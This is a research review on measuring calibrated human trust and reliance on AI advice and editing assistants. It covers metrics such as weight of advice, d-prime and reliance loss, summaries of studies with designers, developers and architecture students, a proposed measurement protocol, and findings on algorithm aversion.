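If an editor thinks an article should be cut by 200 words, the assistant recommends 400, and the editor settles on 250, the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The measure is undefined when the editor and the assistant start with the same number.

None of these measures takes into account whether the AI was right. Someone who switches from a correct answer to a wrong one scores the same as someone who switches from a wrong answer to a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI advice, found that eight measured agreement and eight measured switching, and warns that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

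Researchers can also track whether users check the assistant's edits, perhaps the most natural measure for editing, by recording whether they open the changed file, compare it with the original or run the tests. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little checking combined with heavy reliance may be a sign of over-reliance even when other measures look fine. But a user who leaves spelling fixes unchecked because errors are rare and do little harm is behaving sensibly. To interpret a checking rate, researchers need to know how reliable the assistant is, how much effort checking takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

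### Comparing trust with reliability

The most direct comparison asks the user for a percentage and subtracts:

calibration gap = expected accuracy − actual accuracy

A positive gap is over-trust and a negative one is under-trust. Positive and negative gaps partly cancel when averaged, as they did for the user who expected 85% on both spelling and tables. Averaging the sizes of that user's gaps, 10 and 25 points, gives 17.5 points, which better summarizes how wrong the user was but doesn't show the direction.

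Ventura and colleagues used a version of this gap in their study of 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions and rated each prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Trust ratings and accuracy estimates had a correlation of 0.87, and Ventura and colleagues worry that participants couldn't tell the concepts apart. This overlap is partly useful for measuring calibration, because people asked how much they trust a particular output seem to answer with roughly how accurate they expect it to be.

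Whether a user's trust matches an assistant's accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose a proofreading assistant changes 50 words in a text with 90 misspellings, and 45 of the changes are correct. Its precision, the share of its changes that are right, is 90%. Its recall, the share of the misspellings it fixed, is 50%. A user who estimates its accuracy at about 80% trusts it too little if accuracy means precision and too much if it means recall. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six such benchmarks and got different results. Scores on a general trust questionnaire were statistically indistinguishable from recall in four of five experimental groups. In all five groups, ratings of individual predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy participants had seen. The researchers suspect that these matches are coincidental.

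Ventura and colleagues' results also show how easy it is to misread a gap between trust and reliability. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. Which set they saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, but on average 30.6% of the variation in how far that trust was from the benchmarks. The researchers conclude that participants noticed the differences in quality, but the figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. If everyone's trust stayed the same while accuracy varied between sets, the gap would still vary because it is the difference between the two.

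Only a minority of studies calculate the gap between trust and reliability. In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most commonly gave people systems of different reliability and tested whether the more reliable one got higher trust ratings. Chen and colleagues, for example, used systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Wischnewski and colleagues criticize this comparison for being only relative. People who rate the better system higher can tell the two apart, but they may still trust both too much.

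Other studies correlate trust with reliability, across conditions or over time:

correlation = covariance of trust and reliability ÷ (standard deviation of trust × standard deviation of reliability)

The correlation between trust and reliability can also be high when trust is poorly calibrated. Suppose an assistant gets three kinds of edit right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a user expects 80%, 84% and 87%. The correlation is 1, because trust rises by a fifth of a point for each point of reliability. Yet the user over-trusts the worst kind by 20 points and under-trusts the best by 8. The slope of 0.2 would show the poor resolution, meaning that trust changes too little as reliability changes. A slope can also be too steep. Merritt and colleagues, whose study the survey describes, measured how far each person's trust moved with reliability and cautioned that people whose trust moves a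 great deal may be overreacting.

A study has to measure the same people repeatedly to track how their trust changes over time. In 49 of the survey's 96 papers, each participant experienced only one condition. None of the studies took place in the field, so the survey provides little evidence about how trust follows reliability over months of ordinary work.

In a smaller group of studies, researchers work out the ideal behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking each image themselves or by leaving it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images they should delegate. Delegating more than that might count as over-trust, and delegating fewer as under-trust. But Wischnewski and colleagues note that people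 may delegate more to reduce their workload, in which case the departure is weak evidence about trust.

### Putting trust, delegation and capability on one scale

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University propose measuring trust, reliance and reliability in percentages. Their paper, *Quantifying Calibration*, describes a planned study of about 100 Americans who will play a sorting game with a robot called Otto. Puzzle pieces travel down a conveyor belt, and the player decides at each moment what share of them to leave to Otto. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and the player reports how much they trust Otto and how much they trust themselves. Otto never sorts a piece wrongly, but it sorts only 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, depending on the round.

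The study would let researchers compare trust with capability, delegation with capability, and trust with delegation. The paper presents no results and gives no formula for the "Calibration Ratio" it names. The study's main advantage over a 12-item questionnaire is that a trust rating of 50% and a capability of 50% at least look like the same kind of quantity.

Matching delegation to capability is harder to justify. Before the main rounds, the game adjusts the belt speed until the player can sort 80% of the pieces alone. Suppose this is a fixed limit, so a player given that many pieces or fewer sorts them all. The player should then keep 80% of the pieces and hand over the 20% they would have missed, however good or bad Otto is. If Otto's capability is 80%, this gets 96% of the pieces sorted, while "matching" by handing over 80% gets only 84% sorted. Trust should equal capability, but the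 best amount of reliance also depends on what the person can do without help.

### One hundred edits

The same mistake is easy to make with acceptance rates. Suppose an assistant makes 100 edits, 80 good and 20 bad, and two users decide which to accept.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Bad edits accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 80% |
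| Acceptance rate minus reliability | +10 points | 0 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 68 |
| d-prime | 1.1 | 0 |

B accepts 80% of the edits from an assistant that is right 80% of the time. If a researcher measures trust by acceptance rate, B looks perfectly calibrated and A looks over-trusting. But B accepts 80% of both the good and the bad edits, so B could have done as well, on average, by rejecting every fifth edit without reading any. B would have made 12 more right decisions per 100 edits by accepting everything.

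Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, offers a measure of discrimination called d-prime:

d-prime = *z*(share of good edits accepted) − *z*(share of bad edits accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. Under this model, each edit gives the user an impression of soundness, good edits tend to give better impressions than bad ones, and the user accepts any edit whose impression is above some threshold. D-prime is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad edits. For A it is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1, and for B it is 0.84 − 0.84, or 0.

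The measure of the threshold is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. It is about −1.1 for A and −0.8 for B, and a negative value means the user is inclined to accept edits. Researchers can therefore distinguish a user who can't tell good edits from bad from one who can but accepts nearly everything, and A is closer to the second.

D-prime doesn't account for how serious each type of mistake is. A makes 18 wrong decisions, compared with 20 for someone who accepts every edit unread. If all mistakes are equally serious, A has reviewed 100 edits to avoid two mistakes. If accepting a bad edit is ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, A's review cuts the weighted total of mistakes from 200 to 144 and may be well worth the time.

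Estimating d-prime precisely also requires many bad edits. With only 20, A's true d-prime could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.9. An assistant that is right 98% of the time makes only about two bad edits per hundred, too few for a useful estimate. If a user accepts every good edit, *z* is infinite, and the researcher has to adjust the data before calculating d-prime.

Many studies of AI advice report the two error rates separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept (70% for A, 80% for B), and under-reliance is the share of right advice they reject (5% for A, 20% for B). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 of the 22 studies measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance without under-reliance. Someone who rejected every edit would have an over-reliance rate of zero, which would look ideal if under-reliance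 weren't measured.

The total number of right decisions can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, following more of it improves the total. B could go from 68 right decisions to 80 by following more advice, with a d-prime of 0 throughout.

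### Counting from the user's own first answer

Discrimination between good and bad advice still leaves out what the person would have done alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that take it into account:

relative AI reliance = times the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ times the person was first wrong and the AI right

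relative self-reliance = times the person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ times the person was first right and the AI wrong

Imagine a proofreader who decides whether each of 100 sentences contains a grammatical mistake, sees an assistant's verdict and decides again. These are their first answers:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader right at first | 56 | 14 |
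| Proofreader wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

Suppose the proofreader switches to the assistant's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where only the assistant was right, and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 14 cases where only they were right. Relative AI reliance is then 75% and relative self-reliance is 50%. A proofreader who always deferred to the assistant would score 100% and 0%, and one who never did would score the reverse, so neither ratio is very informative without the other.

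*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that only listed the important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. A study that measured only relative AI reliance would have reported an improvement. The two ratios together suggest that people relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, though the ranges are too wide to say by how much.

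The ratios leave out every case where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong to begin with. For the proofreader, that is 62 of the 100 sentences, and relative self-reliance is calculated from only 14. Researchers disagree about whether the omitted cases matter. If the proofreader and the assistant both miss a mistake and the proofreader's final answer is still wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out, since the proofreader would have missed the mistake anyway. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third, which classifies all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

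The person also has to answer before seeing the AI's output. That is easy to arrange for a yes-or-no question, but people often use an editing assistant to avoid writing their own version first.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

All these counts depend on how a decision turned out. If advice has a 95% chance of being right and happens to be wrong, the person who took it counts as over-reliant, although taking it was sensible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this produces contradictions. When people helped by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. Yet by the usual count, their problem is often over-reliance, because most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice.

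Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks either the person's first answer or the AI's. The reliance level is how often the person goes with the AI when the two differ, which is the switch fraction again. Reliance is too high or too low only in relation to the level the ideal decision-maker would choose. The framework then turns the results into payoffs:

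- *R*₀ is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- *R* is the payoff of the ideal decision-maker.
- *R*ₘ is the best payoff possible at the person's actual reliance level.
- *B* is the payoff the person actually gets.

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

The proofreader earns one point for each right answer. Always following the assistant earns 80 points and always ignoring it earns 70, so *R*₀ is 80. A decision-maker who always knew which of them to believe would earn 94, missing only the 6 sentences that both got wrong. The proofreader followed the assistant in 25 of the 38 disagreements, when the ideal number was 24. Following it 25 times could have earned at most 93 points, but the proofreader earned 81. Each loss is divided by the 14 points between 80 and 94. Reliance loss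 is 1 ÷ 14, or 7%, because the proofreader followed the assistant almost exactly as often as they should have. Discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, because they often misjudged when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original study had suggested that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The re-analysis confirmed that people relied on it too much, but this accounted for very little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. If editing is similar, telling users that an assistant is right 80% of the time would correct their over-reliance but leave most of their mistakes about which suggestions to accept.

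Two other re-analyses gave different results. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the participants. The experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who had to make their own prediction first came closer to the ideal reliance level, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Asking for a first answer, as most of these measures require, may therefore change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

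The framework's weak point is *R*. In the example, a payoff of 94 is possible only if somebody could have known which verdict was right every time. If the sentences contained no clue to the right verdict, no decision-maker could have reached 94, and using it exaggerates the proofreader's discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both an upper limit of this kind and a lower limit that groups similar cases together. When the ideal decision-maker barely beats *R*₀, as with the hotel reviews, both formulas also divide by a number close to zero, which makes small differences in payoff look very large.

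Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves, and the formula doesn't separate the two. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) studied the second possibility in *Who Should I Trust*. They argue that people shouldn't reject an AI's advice just because it is unlikely to be right, if they are even less likely to be right themselves. They estimated each participant's chance of being right about a stranger's income from how that person was likely to judge similar cases, then compared it with the AI's chance to steer the participant towards the AI or towards their own judgement. In an experiment with 293 people, this led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. By the same reasoning, a user who would get half of a set of table restructurings right by hand does better with an assistant that gets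 only 60% right.

The framework also allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes settle on an answer that is neither. This is very common in editing. For example, the tenant could keep the assistant's shorter letter but put the condition about the boiler back in and rewrite the last line.

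## How are these measures adapted to generative editing and design tools?

Measures from AI-advice research assume that a question has a right answer, that the person has already answered it, and that they then either take or leave the advice. Editing often meets none of these conditions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that researchers had developed reliance measures mostly for classification tasks and had rarely studied people who can change the AI's output. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire for students, similarly notes that a student and an AI produce an essay together over many exchanges, and that people can disagree about how good it is.

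An edit can be partly right. The assistant cut the tenant's letter to the right length but dropped the condition about the boiler. Scoring the whole edit as a success or a failure misjudges one of those results, and giving it half marks doesn't show which part went wrong.

Several different edits can also satisfy the same instruction. In *VETO*, a study of how to protect photographs from AI editing, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of the intended result for each of their test edits, but they warn that it isn't the only correct result.

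An edit may fail partly because of the request. In WordInferBench, the same agent did much better when the instruction pointed to an example than when the agent had to infer the formatting. An assistant's reliability therefore depends partly on who is asking, so two users can have quite different expectations of the same assistant and both be well calibrated.

Most users also have no first answer of their own to compare with the assistant's, so researchers can't calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice or Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios.

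Finally, users may accept an edit while planning to fix it. The programmers interviewed for *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) often treated the AI's suggestions as drafts. Someone who accepts a 60-line rewrite to cut it to ten lines shows some trust in it, but much less than someone who accepts it and leaves it unchanged.

### How far people agree on whether an edit worked

If there is no answer key, researchers can ask people to judge the edits. Grebe and colleagues' raters passed an edit only if it met four conditions: the requested change was clearly there and correct, there were no important unrequested changes, people and objects kept their identity, and the image had no major visual defects. Five raters each judged the same 300 images. On average, two raters agreed 82.1% of the time on whether an edit had succeeded.

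That figure is probably too high for ordinary editing. In four-fifths of the 300 cases, the researchers had added faint noise to the original photograph to sabotage the edit, and ruined images are easy to mark as failures. For the unprotected photographs, agreement was 75.3% on edits by FLUX.2 and 63.3% on edits by FIBO-Edit. There were only 30 such images per editor, so these two figures are rough.

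Disagreement between raters limits the accuracy of calibration scores. Suppose every edit is either good or bad, and each rater independently misjudges one in seven. Two raters then agree about 75% of the time, as they did for FLUX.2. If 90% of an assistant's edits are good, a single rater passes only 79% of all edits on average, so a user who correctly expects 90% appears to over-trust the assistant by 11 points. A majority vote of five raters raises the measured rate to 88%. If each rater misjudges one edit in four, which gives roughly the agreement for FIBO-Edit, a single rater passes 70% of edits and a majority of five passes 82%.

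This calculation assumes that the raters are making mistakes about a fact. But some of them may have different standards, in which case adding raters gives a more precise average of opinion but doesn't reveal a right answer.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge can change whether a user's trust counts as too high or too low. In Grebe and colleagues' main evaluation, FIBO-Edit made 150 changes within existing scenes in unprotected images. Human raters passed 86% of them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 67%. A user who expected 77% to pass would under-trust the editor by 9 points by the human ratings and over-trust it by 10 by Gemini's. Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that Gemini is always stricter, because on another set of unprotected edits, made by FLUX.2, Gemini passed 79% and the human raters passed 67%.

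### Architecture students thinking aloud

In *Human-Gen AI Co-Design*, Guo, Borghini and colleagues (2025) studied what made trust rise and fall, which did not require an answer key. (This is a different team from the one that separated reliance loss from discrimination loss.) They asked 12 final-year architecture students to design a dwelling for a relative beside an existing house. The dwelling had to fit a bedroom, a bathroom, a desk and space for clothes into less than 20 square metres. Three students were new to generative AI, and the other nine had only experimented with it.

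Each student worked on a tablet for an hour, sketching or typing requests and getting three images back for each one. GPT-4 interpreted the sketches and a Stability AI model drew the images. The students explored the tool for 10 minutes, then spent 20 minutes on the layout, 20 on the building's form and 10 on anything left over. They thought aloud throughout. The 12 hours of recordings contained 144 image generations and 896 comments related to trust, about six per generation.

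The researchers looked at moments when a student generated an image, saved one, deleted one or revised a request. For each, they coded whether the image matched what the student had in mind, whether trust went up or down, and what had caused the change. They report 23 causes, which they call factors, although they name only 22. The factors fall into six categories:

- intent alignment, such as whether the tool understood a symbol in the sketch or included everything requested
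- design exploration, such as whether it offered useful new ideas or kept repeating itself
- aesthetics, including materials and atmosphere
- plausibility, meaning whether someone could build and use the design
- iterative adaptability, or how well it refined earlier images
- consistency from one generation to the next

For each factor, they calculated a score from −1 to 1 for every student and then averaged the students' scores:

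student's sentiment = (positive comments − negative comments) ÷ (positive comments + negative comments)

Averaging this way gives a student who made one comment as much weight as a student who made 40. If one student makes a single positive comment about a factor and another makes 10 positive and 30 negative ones, their scores are 1 and −0.5. The average is 0.25, which looks mildly favourable, although 30 of the 41 comments were negative.

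The students talked most about whether the tool had kept the spirit of their design, included everything they asked for and reproduced the key elements of their sketch. They praised the tool on these points about as often as they criticized it. Attractive images, fitting atmosphere and inspiring ideas mostly raised trust. Trust fell when designs were impractical or broke architectural conventions, when the tool repeated itself, and when it couldn't reproduce something it had drawn before. The students also often complained that the tool misread symbols.

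Some failures to follow the request raised students' trust. One student asked for a study desk and chairs and got a sofa and side table, which could also be used for reading. Another wanted a fancy terrace and got outdoor lights that weren't in the sketch. A test like WordEval would fail the first result and might penalise the second as an unrequested change. But the students had been told to look for inspiration, unlike the tenant, who would have had no use for a pleasant surprise in the letter. Even so, the students disagreed about such surprises, and some treated them as mistakes.

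Ten of the 12 students described the tool as if it had preferences or intentions, saying, for example, that it liked wooden doors. Guo and colleagues observed that these students were more patient after a failure and adjusted their requests, much as they might with a coworker. One student asked for an atrium, didn't see one, and concluded that the tool had hidden it behind something else. His later requests eventually worked. But students also came to expect the tool to understand hints, so their sketches became harder to interpret, and the researchers think this contributed to the complaints about misread symbols. The students' trust may have affected how reliably the tool worked by changing the requests they made.

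Guo and colleagues measured changes in trust, although they describe them as trust calibration. They didn't ask students how often they expected the tool to succeed, and didn't measure how often it did. A student whose trust falls after three poor images may be correcting an inflated expectation or overreacting to bad luck, and the student's comments would be the same in both cases.

The comments can't be used to estimate a success rate either. Guo and colleagues suspect that students mentioned plausibility mainly when it was missing. A student who says nothing about nine sensible buildings and complains about the tenth gives plausibility a score of −1, the same as a student who complains about ten absurd ones. The study is more useful as a list of what designers notice, which could help researchers decide what to ask about.

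### Designers and a scoring AI

What counts as appropriate reliance is less obvious in creative work. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers at a Japanese online advertising company. The company's AI, which the paper calls AdScoreAI, predicts how well an advertisement will perform and scores it, but doesn't edit it. Designers upload several versions, compare the scores and keep revising until one beats the best-performing advertisement currently running in the project.

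Ogawa and colleagues define appropriate trust as an accurate understanding of what the AI can do, and appropriate reliance as knowing when to use its output and when to use one's own judgement. In studies with an answer key, appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The designers in their study, however, had open-ended goals and made many small choices. The researchers thought collaboration worked best for designers who divided the work, letting the AI handle effectiveness while they handled appearance.

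This is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting a system for particular functions. It would suit editing too, since a writer might trust an assistant to shorten a letter but judge for themselves whether the result sounds friendly. But one of the most experienced designers rejected the division, arguing that an advertisement's looks are part of what makes it effective. That designer had lost all trust in the AI after it gave a high score to a picture of the Earth exploding in a campaign aimed at women.

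The company can eventually check the AI's scores against how each advertisement performs. One designer described trusting the AI more when a high-scoring advertisement did well and less when it didn't. However, Ogawa and colleagues give no figures for the AI's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the designers who trusted it were better calibrated than the one who didn't.

The interviews do show that people can rely on a tool without trusting it when they have to use it. Designers had to beat the benchmark whether or not they believed in the score. Ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent on adjustments to beat it, and one admitted that, when time was short, they used tricks that had little to do with good design. Software logs would show all of them relying on the AI every day. Resentment may have been stronger than the interviews suggest, since both interviewers worked for the parent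 company that built the AI, and the designers who disliked it most may already have left.

### New questionnaires

Researchers have also written questionnaires for generative AI, partly because chatbots hold conversations and earlier automated systems mostly didn't. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a 22-item scale from surveys in China and the United States, with 1,546 people in the first round and 1,426 in the second. It measures affective trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Half the items concern affection or goodwill, such as "AI is my close friend". The competence items include "The AI is reliable" and one about speed, but none covers how often the output is right.

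De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, developed a shorter scale with data from 1,000 Americans, of whom 521 had used a language model. Its six items cover closeness to language models and reliance on them. The draft item closest to measuring reliability was about whether the models work competently and precisely, without hallucinations. The researchers dropped it because answers to it were related to both closeness and reliance, and they argue that the other reliance items capture the same information.

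Another item on the scale is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". People who agreed with it also tended to agree with the items expressing more trust, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that many reacted only to its first half. An editor who reads every change before keeping it would agree with the second half, and the scale would count that agreement as higher trust even though it reflects a habit of checking.

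Neither questionnaire separates one editing task from another. *What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for editing because its survey of 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft combined a four-item trust scale with questions about what the tools do well. Developers trusted the tools more if they rated the output highly, found the tools useful, and thought the tools stayed aligned with their goals. The questions about goals come close to covering unrequested changes. But the survey compares trust with developers' opinions of quality, and both could be too high.

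Small studies of design tools often use simpler scales. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), user interface designers rated AI tools on five items, scoring each 1 for good, 0 for okay or −1 for poor. The average total score was −0.1 for existing tools and 3.65 for the researchers' own model, but the study had too few participants for statistical tests. A scorecard like this can show which tool people prefer, but not whether their preference is mistaken.

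### High scores and medium trust

A study of software documentation shows what can go wrong when researchers compare trust with a quality score. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, tested an AI agent that drafts documents on how a company's software fits together. The agent's regenerated versions of 13 existing documents scored 100% for completeness and 93% for consistency. Thirteen architects and engineers then each spent about half an hour producing a document with the agent and improving it. When asked how much they trusted the generated diagrams, five answered medium, three medium-high and only two high. One answered medium-low, one reached medium-high after a second attempt, and one couldn't judge because the diagram failed to display.

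The scores don't establish that the practitioners under-trusted the assistant, because the 13 scored documents weren't the ones the practitioners judged. The scorer was a language model from the same family as the agent's, and it may have given higher scores to writing like its own. The scoring criteria covered structure, such as whether every section was present and the names matched, but not whether the design was correct, so a consistency score of 93% doesn't mean that 93% of the statements are true.

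The practitioners had good reasons for caution. Nine of the 13 found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who noticed no errors lacked both knowledge of the feature and time to review the draft. Several people trusted the agent less when it had to infer something that wasn't in the company's files, which is sensible if its errors come from inference. Medium trust may well have been about right, but the study had no measure of correctness to confirm this.

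Nine of the 13 people kept the agent's output largely unchanged. Nine had also found or suspected an error, so at least five did both. Several blamed the time limit or their unfamiliarity with the feature, and Klatt and colleagues caution against reading their acceptance as approval. Eleven said they would refuse to use such a document unless a human had reviewed it.

### Acceptance, survival and ratings after each turn

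Acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to collect because the software can record it automatically, but it varies for reasons other than trust. According to *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of research on AI in software engineering, developers accepted multi-line suggestions more often when making large changes than small ones, and accepted fewer suggestions in test files. A programmer who finishes writing tests and starts on a big new feature may therefore accept more suggestions without trusting the assistant any more.

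Developers in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* were more likely to accept suggestions on tasks that were either very familiar or very unfamiliar, perhaps because they could check suggestions quickly on familiar tasks and hardly at all on unfamiliar ones. Like the agreement measure, acceptance can't show whether trust is appropriate, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out. Acceptance rate is still useful for spotting changes within one kind of task, such as a sudden drop after an update.

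For writing and coding, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's output people adopt, for example in words. A researcher can extend this by checking how much of an edit survives until the user sends the letter or releases the code:

survival = words from the assistant's version still present later ÷ words in the assistant's version

Survival can distinguish someone who keeps an edit from someone who accepts it and then rewrites it, but it weights all words equally. Suppose the assistant cuts the tenant's letter to 150 words, and the tenant notices the missing condition and puts back "once the boiler works". Survival is 100% because all 150 words are still there, and it would also be 100% if the tenant missed the error and posted the letter. A measure that counted insertions would detect the repair, but only as a change of less than 3%. A user who rewrote a good paragraph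 as a matter of taste would lower the score much more.

Ratings after each turn show how trust develops during a session. *Authorship Drift* (2026) collected them during AI-assisted writing and could therefore compare trust across types of request. But users who have just seen a result may rate that result rather than what they expect from the next one. Asking for a prediction before each edit avoids this. Users also take different numbers of turns, so pooling all the ratings gives more weight to those who asked for more revisions.

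*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a way to combine ratings with behaviour while a person is using an AI system. At each step, it estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, and tracks the difference. This distinguishes over-trust from under-trust, but the result depends on how the researchers convert ratings into probabilities. In their formula, someone who gives the system top marks for reliability and predictability has a self-reported trust of 0.7, and someone who gives it the lowest marks has 0.3. The behavioural estimate then gets a weight of about 84%. With other reasonable choices, the same user could appear over-trusting or well calibrated.

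### A workable protocol

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for measuring calibration in editing, but researchers could assemble one from existing methods. Estimating the assistant's success rate precisely would take many edits. If 30 of 40 edits are good, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 300 edits of the same type. Few users would review that many, so researchers could collect real requests, run them through the assistant, have outside raters judge the results, and divide the edits among many participants.

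1. **Predict.** The participant sees the original and the request, and estimates how many of five outside raters will pass the edit. This puts the prediction and the outcome on the same scale, so the raters' strictness no longer looks like miscalibration. Participants first need a few rated examples to learn the standard, as Grebe and colleagues' raters did in their tutorial. Researchers could ask for a bid to use the assistant instead, but a bid also reflects how much the person dislikes the task.
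2. **Inspect.** The participant sees the edit and can compare it with the original. The software records whether they do and for how long, and they make a second prediction.
3. **Decide.** The choices are to keep the edit unchanged, keep it and fix it, try a different request, or undo it. Separating the first two solves the problem of people who accept an edit as a draft. Participants need to gain or lose something, such as a bonus that shrinks with each bad edit they keep and each minute they spend.
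4. **Rate.** Five raters judge the requested change and the rest of the work separately, without knowing which assistant made the edit or what the participant decided. They also mark requests that were too vague to carry out. For text, they could rate the original and the edited version on the same scale. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) did this with paragraphs, comparing, for example, how knowledgeable the writer seemed in each.
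5. **Compare.** Researchers calculate the gap between predictions and ratings for each type of task, then check whether participants kept good edits more often than bad ones.

A reliable assistant may produce too few bad edits for the last comparison. Researchers could plant some, as *Tailored to you* (2026) did in a test of creativity. Participants listed uses for a paperclip with the help of 20 AI suggestions, ten of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The researchers counted how many of those ten each person submitted. But copying suggestions carried no penalty, so some people may have copied them without believing them. Planted errors also make the assistant less reliable than usual, so they belong in a separate session from the predictions. A fully simulated tool, such as a mock colouring program, would let researchers set the error rate exactly, but it would reveal little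 about real assistants.

The results for two types of edit might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Shortening | Changing the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of raters expected to pass the edit | 88% | 70% |
| Average share who passed it | 72% | 71% |
| Gap | +16 points | −1 point |
| Edits most raters passed that participants kept unchanged | 90% | 55% |
| Edits most raters failed that participants kept unchanged | 75% | 50% |

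When the assistant shortens a letter, participants expect too much of it and keep most of the bad edits, so they need both lower expectations and help finding errors. When it changes the tone, their predictions are accurate, but their decisions about which edits to keep are almost unrelated to the raters' verdicts. They may be poor judges of tone, or they may want a different tone from the one the raters like. To find out which, researchers would also need some participants to edit their own letters. For those letters, the participant should judge the tone, and the raters should judge only whether the rest of the letter still means the same thing.

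## How does the frequency of errors affect trust?

People who see an automated system make mistakes often lose confidence in it, sometimes enough to reject a system that performs better than they do. When mistakes are rare, people tend to trust the system too much, stop checking its work and miss the few mistakes that occur. This evidence comes from forecasting, quiz questions, flight simulators and a colouring game, not from real editing assistants, so it applies only as far as those tasks resemble editing.

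### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on why people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate statistical model. In the first, participants played a business-school admissions officer and predicted past students' class rank as a percentile. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, a second made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

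Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had just seen it outperform them. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which their error was nearly twice the model's. The result for people who had seen the model win could be due to chance only in the smaller of the two airline experiments.

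Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated the model 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it 2.49. Seeing their own results had less effect on people's self-confidence. They rated themselves 2.47, compared with 2.70 for people who had seen no results, a difference that could be due to chance.

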